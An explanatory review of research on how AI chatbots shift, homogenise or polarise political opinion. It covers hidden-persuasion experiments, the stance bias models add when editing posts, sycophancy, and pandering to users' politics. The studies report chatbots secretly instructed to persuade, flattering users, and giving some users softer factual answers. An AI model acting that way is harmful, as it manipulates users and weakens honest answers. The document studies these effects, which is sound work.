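In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic, paid people to discuss it and measured their opinions within minutes. In ordinary life, people choose their own topics, hear from other sources and have time to forget. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens under more natural conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

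Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

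Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points) for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have changed the vote by about 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion by about 1, an estimate that could not be distinguished from zero.

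One reason for the small effect was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to jobs and money. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen a mention, so the team added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to the app. By the end, 40% still had not seen a mention. Topics that are harder to work into other conversations would have come up even less often, since only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration.

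The mentions had little effect even on people who saw them. The researchers estimate that receiving the chatbot's arguments at least once moved opinion by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation.

The experiment also gives some evidence about repeated exposure. Weekly surveys showed no clear trend in the effect over the eight weeks, although it should have grown if small nudges added up. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the arguments heard them more than twice as often as people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. Even they averaged fewer than two conversations that included the arguments, so the study can't show what would happen to someone who asked a slanted chatbot about politics every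 day.

Some effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original change remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This test is closer to an everyday question than the rest of their study, since the user raised the topic and the chatbot gave a one-sided answer. The effects of the history summaries and the autocomplete may last too, but both teams measured opinion only right after the task.

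Competing sources could weaken any of these effects. After GPT-4o had talked people into a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims lowered their belief to below its starting level. But that correction came immediately and told people that the AI had misled them. A reader whose chatbot consistently leaves out one side's best arguments may never come across a correction.

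Users who received hidden persuasion were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably change more opinions but also make its efforts easier to detect.

The field experiment does not establish how much harm an unintended slant does. It covered only one topic, basic income, which the chatbot usually had to bring up, and the ordinary version used for comparison may also have had a slant. A model's default slant could affect its answers on many topics whenever users ask about politics. Anthropic found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Velez and colleagues. A better test would give people chatbots with different default slants for several months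 and let them ask whatever they liked. It would need a very large sample to detect shifts that are too small to matter to one person but could matter across a population.

The table lists the main results. Effects on different scales are not directly comparable, and neither are effects on different topics.

| Study | Sample | What the AI did | Comparison | Change in opinion or belief | Time of measurement |
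|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 1,912 in the US | Summarised history by default | Wikipedia | 0.10 of a point on a 1–5 scale (*d* = 0.14) | Right after reading |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 in the UK | Answered research questions | Search engine | No clear difference in knowledge or political views | Right after research |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | 1,485 | Suggested biased phrases | Writing without AI | Almost 0.5 on a 1–5 scale | Right after writing |
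| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | 2,566 of 3,160 completed the final survey | Slipped in arguments for eight weeks | Ordinary chatbot | 0.05 on a 1–5 scale (0.034 standard deviations) | End of the eight weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | 1,406 | Argued in one conversation | Unrelated conversation | 0.49 on a 1–5 scale (0.36 standard deviations) | Right after the conversation |
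| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 responses in the UK | Argued in one conversation | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 on average | Right after; 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later |
| Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o | 814 in the US | Argued for or against a conspiracy theory | Own earlier rating | Up 11.9 or down 12.9 points out of 100 | Right after the conversation |

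## Do small shifts add up to more uniform public opinion?

Small shifts can add up to a larger change in average opinion, at least in a mathematical model of people who read one another's AI-edited posts. Researchers have not shown that AI has made opinions more uniform in any real population. They have better evidence that it makes people's writing and ideas more alike, but people who write in the same style can still vote for different parties.

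### Averages and variety

Most persuasion experiments compare averages. GPT-4o's history summaries, for instance, left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but that result doesn't show whether the readers became more alike. A leftward shift narrows the spread of opinion if it mainly moves people on the right, and widens it if it mainly moves people already on the left. To detect homogenisation, researchers have to compare the spread of opinions with and without AI, for example using the standard deviation.

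Evidence that AI shifts people's opinions is often cited in arguments that it reduces variety. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that AI is making people's language, perspectives and reasoning less varied. Their evidence on perspectives includes the experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave people a biased writing assistant. But the assistant praised social media for some participants and criticised it for others. Each group moved towards its own assistant's view, which would, if anything, push the two groups apart.

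A narrower range of opinion is a worry on contested questions, but it can also mean that people are coming to agree on a settled fact, which is not a loss.

### Bias in edited posts

AI can influence public debate by changing what people write to one another. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a tool that rewrote users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models edit human-written posts and arguments on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers, which are programs that sort texts, together scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

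All nine models tilted texts in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's small Gemma 3 12B model made social media posts more favourable to feminism, abortion and Hillary Clinton, but also to Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. A left-wing slant can't explain the shifts on Trump and atheism. Part of the cause may be that models tend to make posts sound positive, which makes them more favourable to whatever they are about.

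These results cover only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would share a post that contradicts their view, but the models also produced many edits that switched sides. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, but less than 1% of those in favour into posts against. For the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 1%. On the minimum wage, Luna turned 8% of the arguments against it into posts in favour, and 1% of those in favour into posts against. Some of these reversals seem to have happened because the model missed the writer's sarcasm. For example, one writer mocked a report of ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The French model Ministral returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag for climate action.

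A model's stated opinions only partly predict how it will edit posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits shifted posts against it. A political questionnaire could therefore miss a bias that affects what thousands of people post.

The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87% of the original posts, but nobody checked the edited versions with human readers. Editing may also make posts clearer and so easier to classify, but this should push posts on both sides towards the extremes, so it can't easily explain a tilt in one direction.

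### How a tilt spreads

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts and revise their own views. They adapted a standard model from sociology, in which every opinion is a number from 0 to 1.

Each person starts with an *innate opinion* and always gives it some weight, λ, which represents stubbornness. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to the posts of their neighbours in the network. Some neighbours may count more than others. In each round:

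new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' posts

Without AI, posts express exactly what their writers think. With AI, neighbours see an edited version. In the simplest form of the model, the edit turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the AI's *neutral point*, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps. The neutral point need not be politically neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

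The *one-off bias* is the average change that the AI would make to people's innate opinions if they posted them once, before influencing each other. It equals (1 − m) × (ν − average innate opinion). Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits every post, and that each person has as much total influence as everyone else, as in a network of friends who influence each other equally. Then

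long-run shift in the average = (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The network amplifies the bias if this factor is greater than 1, which happens when m(1 − λ) > λ. With m = 0.9, that means any λ below about 0.47. If people are more stubborn than that, the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The average can't move past ν, however easily people change their minds.

### A worked example with two camps

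Suppose two equally large camps disagree about raising the minimum wage. One starts at 0.2, fairly strongly against, and the other at 0.6, mildly in favour. Everyone has a stubbornness of λ = 0.3 and gives 90% of their remaining weight to their own camp and 10% to the other. The AI has m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, so it shifts a post at 0.2 to 0.25 and a post at 0.6 to 0.61. The one-off bias is the average of these changes, 0.03.

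After one round, average opinion has risen by 0.021, because people give only 70% of their weight to the edited posts. In the second round, people write from opinions that have already shifted and the AI tilts their posts again, which brings the total rise to 0.034. The total reaches 0.043 after the third round and eventually levels off at 0.057, about 1.9 times the one-off bias (0.7 ÷ 0.37).

| | Camp against | Camp in favour | Average | Gap |
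|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinions | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Long run without AI | 0.264 | 0.536 | 0.400 | 0.273 |
| Long run with AI | 0.336 | 0.578 | 0.457 | 0.242 |

The AI raises the average and brings the camps closer together, but most of the narrowing comes from ordinary contact between the camps. Contact alone reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.27, and adding the AI reduces it to 0.24.

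Depending on how the AI edits posts, it could reduce the variety of opinions without shifting the average, or the reverse. If the AI's neutral point were 0.4, the same as the average innate opinion, the average would stay at 0.40 but the gap would still fall to 0.24. If it instead added 0.03 to every post, the average would rise to 0.47 and the gap would stay at 0.27. An auditor would have to check both the average and the gap to detect both problems.

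### Simulations and doubtful assumptions

Because real edits aren't linear and real networks are uneven, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using patterns measured in Gemma's edits. In the main simulations, the AI edited all the posts of 60% of users. On abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn and the population was almost evenly split, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

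A high multiple can still mean a small change if the one-off bias is tiny. The simulations also track average opinion, so they don't show whether people became more alike.

One assumption, that people accept the AI's edits, has good support. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a British experiment in which 1,501 people wrote paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full text. The writers were asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

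The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that AI pulls everyone towards one point. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. Writers seemed 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme with AI, and 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up, telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce this exaggeration. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts cut it by about half, but writers then liked the AI's text less. If an AI edit moved every post 10% further from the midpoint of 0.5, the gap between the two camps in the example would grow from 0.27 to 0.31.

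The simulated users are also influenced only by one another, while real people watch the news, talk to colleagues and see posts that no AI has edited. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into conversations for eight weeks, they found no clear sign that its effect built up. This doesn't refute the model, because the experiment did not involve a network of people reading each other's edited posts, but it is a reason not to assume that small influences accumulate.

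People do not always move towards the views they encounter. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes other models in which people ignore opinions far from their own or move away from them. Depending on their settings, these models can produce consensus, two hostile camps or several coexisting groups.

Some researchers simulate people with AI models instead of equations. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. A chatbot told to be neutral had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views. They present this as a hypothesis to test, which is sensible because results can depend on which model plays the people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026),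 people played by Llama usually drifted from the extremes towards mild agreement, while those played by Gemma stayed split about evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", whoever they talked to.

### Writing and ideas

Research on whether AI reduces variety began with studies of writing. In a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, people wrote argumentative essays alone or with AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that using InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained on human feedback, made different authors' essays more similar in vocabulary and content. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that AI made individual writers' stories more creative, which gave each writer a good reason to use it, but made the stories as a group less diverse.

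Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern, but the average effect is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work. AI made different users' ideas more similar in meaning, and the effect was stronger in tasks that limited what counted as a relevant idea than in tasks where people could answer almost anything. Writing slogans for a minimum-wage campaign is closer to the first kind of task, though none of this shows that the slogan writers' opinions would change.

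AI rewriting can make style more uniform even when the message stays the same. Zhivar Sourati's team studied over 880,000 texts, among them political speeches, news articles and stories posted on Reddit, and had three older AI models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In 87% of cases, the original and the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Computer models were also about six percentage points worse at identifying authors' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts than from the originals.

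That high similarity can be reconciled with the tilted posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues found if a general similarity score gives little weight to the writer's position. For example, "The minimum wage should rise" and "the minimum wage should not rise" take opposite positions but share a subject and nearly all their words. The two results also come from different texts and models.

In the British experiment, AI made writers seem more alike to readers on 22 of the 29 qualities rated, partly because it changed weaker writing more. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. Readers would find it harder to tell who was sure of a view and who had doubts, even though the writers may have been just as doubtful as before.

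AI can also push people towards the habits of one culture. Sourati and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with AI help. Their essays became more like Americans' essays and lost details such as local rituals. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that this loss is built into models, because training on mostly English-language, Western text makes the majority's way of thinking the default. They think later adjustments change a model's output but not this underlying default. For public opinion, though, the output matters most, and it can change a good deal. Tsirtsis and colleagues weakened and even reversed Gemma's tilt on abortion by adding a sentence about supporting conservative views to its instructions.

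### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

People who use different chatbots may still end up with similar ideas, because models from different companies can give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They used a program to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of the model and request combinations, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

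Those scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score close to zero because they have almost nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so two answers can score high just because they cover the same topic in a similar format. But that doesn't explain why the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

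The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many rare metaphors and one dominant one, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of the answers. This corrects the earlier description but doesn't suggest much variety, because the answers that committed to a single metaphor varied less than they would have if two metaphors had been equally common.

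The correction does affect the remedy, because if a model can already produce the rarer ideas, users may be able to get them by asking differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither team collected answers from people. If most people also compare time to a river, the models may be no more uniform than the public.

Most of these requests were for creative writing, so the scores don't measure how much models agree about politics. The close agreement Barmettler found on the Swiss questionnaire is better evidence, but it still measures what people can get from chatbots, not what people believe. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar outputs are not a problem in themselves but become one if people rarely come across anything else and if the topics chatbots mention also determine what the public considers important.

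Customised chatbots might preserve some differences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly adapt to an AI that may also adapt to them. Depending on the set-up, the writers either converge on one style or each settle into their own. The model concerns language, so it leaves open whether opinions would also stay different. A chatbot that preserves someone's style could still give them the same political arguments that everyone else gets.

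### Knowledge collapse

A society could also lose variety if people stop looking for unusual information. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, modelled a community that can learn by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI. The AI covers the common part of knowledge and leaves out the extremes. People who do their own research add what they learn to the public record. Peterson estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions and measures its distance from the full truth. "Knowledge collapse" means this distance has become large.

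In a simplified example, 10% of the useful evidence on a subject is unusual, and the AI leaves all of it out. If half of new contributions come from people who relied on the AI, the unusual share of the record falls from 10% to 5%. It won't reach zero as long as the other contributors keep consulting the original sources. But people who see only the record may underestimate how much is left to find, and so have less reason to look.

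In the standard version of Peterson's model, making AI-generated content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. That number follows from the model's settings and is not an estimate for any real society. People in the model can also seek out rare knowledge when they think it is worth the cost, so collapse is not inevitable.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* raises a similar concern with a different argument. In its economic model, someone who works hard on their own problem also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, an economist who studies wages in one town may publish a method that others can use. If an AI recommends an answer, the economist may do less research and shared knowledge may grow more slowly, even if the recommendation is good.

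How serious this is depends on how much AI help reduces people's effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the economic model does not measure this reduction. It also criticises the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. If AI adds discoveries, the shared stock of knowledge could grow even while people contribute less, but it could still become less varied if most of the discoveries came from similar systems.

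The process would be hard to observe from outside. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the main arguments about the minimum wage and then write the whole article themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that software that detects AI-written text would find nothing, even though the AI had chosen the content. Journalists who all read the same top Google results cause a similar problem, so AI's contribution is the difference between its effect and Google's, which nobody has measured.

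### What researchers have measured

The studies differ in what they measured and in whether they looked for a shift or a loss of variety.

| Source | What it measured | Shift or variety | Real people's own opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues, edited posts | Positions expressed in texts | Shift | No |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues, network | Simulated opinions | Shift | No |
| Röttger and colleagues, writing experiment | How readers saw the writers | Both | No |
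| Nature Asia, on Sourati's study | Writing style | Variety | No |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Ideas in creative work | Variety | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models' answers | Variety | No |
| Peterson | Simulated public knowledge | Variety | No |

None of these studies found a narrower range of opinion in a real population. The nearest real-world evidence is about style, which Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani say is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. In their article, which Grimmett describes as an opinion paper, they confidently argue that AI is standardising thought. But they acknowledge in their list of open questions that researchers lack long-term studies of how relying on AI changes people's reasoning.

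The persuasion experiments measured people's opinions, so researchers could reanalyse the data to compare the spread as well as the average. A reanalysis might miss a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve and AI reduces their standard deviation by 3%, an experiment would need roughly 8,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An 11% reduction, about as large as the AI's effect on the gap in the worked example, would need only about 650 people per group, and several of the experiments already have that many.

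## Could chatbots divide people instead?

Chatbots could divide people by adjusting their answers to each user's politics, or people on the left and right could settle on different chatbots whose answers then diverge. Experiments show that parts of both processes can happen. But a study of real ChatGPT accounts found that it adjusted its answers only slightly, and researchers have not shown that chatbots have pushed any population's opinions apart.

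Chatbots can make opinion more uniform only if they give people similar answers. Models from different companies now give very similar answers to political questionnaires, but companies could sell models with different politics. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that this might make users feel less coerced, but might also trap them in echo chambers.

### Why chatbots agree with people

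Sycophancy comes partly from the ratings that developers use in training. Timoneda explains that human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers and that the model generalises from their choices. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a higher minimum wage and half do not. Users approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them, 50% of those that disagree and 70% of balanced ones. A chatbot that always supports an increase gets 65% approval, a balanced one gets 70%, and one that agrees with each user gets 80%. Ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for tailoring its answers to each user, even when the raters as a group lean neither way.

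Companies know that chatbots can be too agreeable. OpenAI once withdrew an overly agreeable update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback, according to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. But users keep rewarding agreement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted sycophantic chatbots more than other versions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a chatbot designed to be objective 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. The ordinary version did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones, so ordinary chatbots may already agree with people about as much as people like.

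The evidence that people find sycophantic replies more objective is weaker. When Cheng's team analysed participants' written comments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of those who had used the sycophantic version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the other version. People seem to have missed the difference between the two, which is still worrying. Warnings may not help much, given the main finding of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

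Much of this research is about personal quarrels rather than politics. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, including accepting false claims, endorsing someone's conduct and supporting their political views. A model could do one of these without the others.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. They found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more overconfident. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes their warning that people's "blindness to sycophantic AI" could create echo chambers.

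A chatbot can entrench a belief without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help them discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Someone who suspects "multiples of four" and sees only 4, 8 and 12 will become more confident in the wrong rule, although every example also fits the right one. People who saw random even numbers found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary GPT model. Even a rational person would make this mistake if they assumed the chatbot's examples were a fair sample. In politics, the equivalent is a chatbot that gives a supporter of a higher minimum wage one accurate success story after another.

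### What memory does to political answers

A chatbot with a memory may be able to guess a user's politics before they state a view. CITP tested this in its pre-election audit of 160 people's ChatGPT accounts by sending each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even under identical conditions, so the repeats measured this normal variation. Two AI judges, which were not told whether memory was on, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

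With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average, about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If users of both parties saw the same shift, the gap between their answers would be 0.20 standard deviations. The tilt seemed to come from emphasis, since ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote and CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

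This effect is small, and CITP warns that the numbers may change as it refines the analysis. The test may also miss some tailoring, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Such a slight tilt would probably move a reader's opinion by even less, though it could recur whenever they asked about politics.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that AI agents used different sources when a stored memory identified the user as a Republican. On average across six models, the first three sources in an answer shifted to the right by 0.12 points, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. Only two of the models, both from OpenAI, showed a significant shift individually. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the usual sources already leaned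 left. If so, tailoring gave Republicans a more balanced list of sources but widened the difference between what the two parties would read.

### The AI Pandering audit

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when users argue with them. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters never named their ideology, but they tried to persuade ChatGPT-4o or Grok of their views on immigration, elections and vaccines. Each conversation ended when the character judged that it had succeeded or never would. The chatbots moved towards the character's starting view in 60–90% of conversations, according to the paper's abstract.

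The team then asked each chatbot the same factual questions in the same session. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the most right-wing character a plain "no" in about 60–70% of its replies, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal characters. In the softer replies, it typically acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. On the cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT's written answers did not vary with the character's politics. Pandering seems to depend on how much a question allows for hedging.

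Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The chatbots may have been conceding to arguments as well as flattering a type of user. The team also studied 7,674 real political conversations, scoring users and ChatGPT from −1 to +1 on whether they used conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant", or liberal ones, such as "undocumented worker". For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's rose by 0.32. This is only weak evidence of pandering, since a clear answer often repeats the words of the question.

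Newer models differ in how they respond to users' views. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's position on abortion. Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes a *Financial Times* analysis that seems to point the other way. The analysis found that chatbots steer committed partisans on both sides away from the extremes, even when they have information about the user's politics. Both findings can be true. Suppose one user is at 0 on a ten-point scale and another is at 10, and a chatbot gives the first an answer at 4 and the second an answer at 6. The answers are tailored, but each is more moderate than the user's own view.

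### When each chatbot learns from its own audience

People could also divide by choosing different chatbots. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a spiral in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. Users choose models that suit their politics, each model learns from its own users' feedback, and the growing differences between models make users' next choice more political.

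Experiments with real people give the first step some support. In an earlier experiment by members of the team, 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose which to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), a left-leaning fact-checking bot would have had a fairly mixed audience, since 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives chose it over a right-leaning one.

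For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On 160 survey questions not used in training, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. In every run, the average difference matched the audiences' politics. With gentler training, the answers differed only 3% to 4% of the time. The audiences were also deliberately extreme. If two models were equally popular, a 20-point gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40.

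The third step is a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, all placed on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The probability that a user chooses a given model is proportional to

e^(−*s* × distance between user and model)

where *s* is how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves:

new position = old position + *r* × (audience's average − old position) − *c* × old position

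Here *r* is how fast the model learns from its audience, and *c* is how strongly its developer pulls it back towards the centre. The main simulation uses *s* = 4, *r* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.01.

A simpler case with two models shows how the spiral starts. The models start at −0.05 and 0.05, with half the users at −0.4 and half at 0.4. A right-leaning user is 0.35 from one model and 0.45 from the other, and so chooses the nearer one 60% of the time. The right-hand model's audience therefore averages 0.08, which is further right than the model, so the model moves to 0.051 and attracts slightly more right-leaning users in the next round. After 100 rounds, the models are at about −0.20 and 0.20.

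If users care half as much about political fit (*s* = 2), the same audience averages only 0.04. The model is already further right than that, so it moves back towards the centre and the difference fades. In this example, the spiral starts only if *s* is above 3. Törnberg and colleagues estimate from the experiment with real people that *s* could be about 1, 2 or 4, depending on the task and on how different the models seemed to users, so only the highest estimate would lead to a spiral here. The full simulation also produces plausible cases on both sides of the threshold, and users' habit of returning to the same model can turn a borderline case into a spiral.

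The simulation assumes that companies train each model on its own users' political feedback, but companies disclose little about whether they do this. It also keeps every user's opinions fixed, so it can't show how people could move apart, only how models could. The team hasn't tested whether users would notice the differences this training creates and switch models because of them.

So far, the market has not split neatly along political lines. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not in the *Washington Post*'s test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Developers could also prevent a spiral by pooling feedback. In a small test by Törnberg and colleagues, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on only 4% when both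 learned from the whole public. A chatbot that tailors its answers to each camp might also keep both as customers, though the two camps would still read different answers.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for effects in a real political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest one, r/politics, written in the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and in the same months a year earlier. They estimated the effect as

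(change after 30 November 2022) − (change after 30 November 2021)

The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. After the launch, liberals' comments moved 0.003 to the left and conservatives' moved 0.003 to the right. The researchers calculated that even this small shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile, whether people were replying to allies or opponents.

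Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to move towards the position of the post they answered. This made replies to allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate, but the first effect was stronger. The polarisation was concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing changed the most after the launch.

That explanation depends on a questionable AI detector. It gave the average comment a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT existed, so it must have misclassified much human writing as AI. The main result doesn't depend on the detector, but the midterm elections of 8 November 2022 could have affected that result. The team found no similar polarisation when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false launch dates, which makes the election a less likely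 cause. The study covers only ChatGPT's first three months, when chatbots and the way people used them were very different from today. It also measures what people wrote, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Polite comments don't prove that the two camps dislike each other less, either. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested this more directly. After talking to a chatbot for five minutes, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on death. The study concluded that the chatbot conversations reduced animosity, which fits the milder tone on Reddit, though people can dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more.

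### Uniformity, division or both

Chatbots will probably divide people if they mainly confirm what each user already thinks, or if companies train separate models for different political audiences. Opinion will probably become more uniform if most people use models with similar defaults that give everyone much the same answer.

Both could also happen at once. If chatbots supply everyone on the left with one set of arguments and everyone on the right with another, each camp becomes more uniform while the two move apart. With two equal camps,

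overall variance = variance within each camp + (gap between camps ÷ 2)²

Suppose the camps' average opinions are 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation within each camp is 0.15. The overall standard deviation is then 0.25. If the standard deviation within each camp falls to 0.10 and the gap grows to 0.46, the overall standard deviation is still 0.25. A survey that reported only the average and the overall standard deviation would miss both changes.

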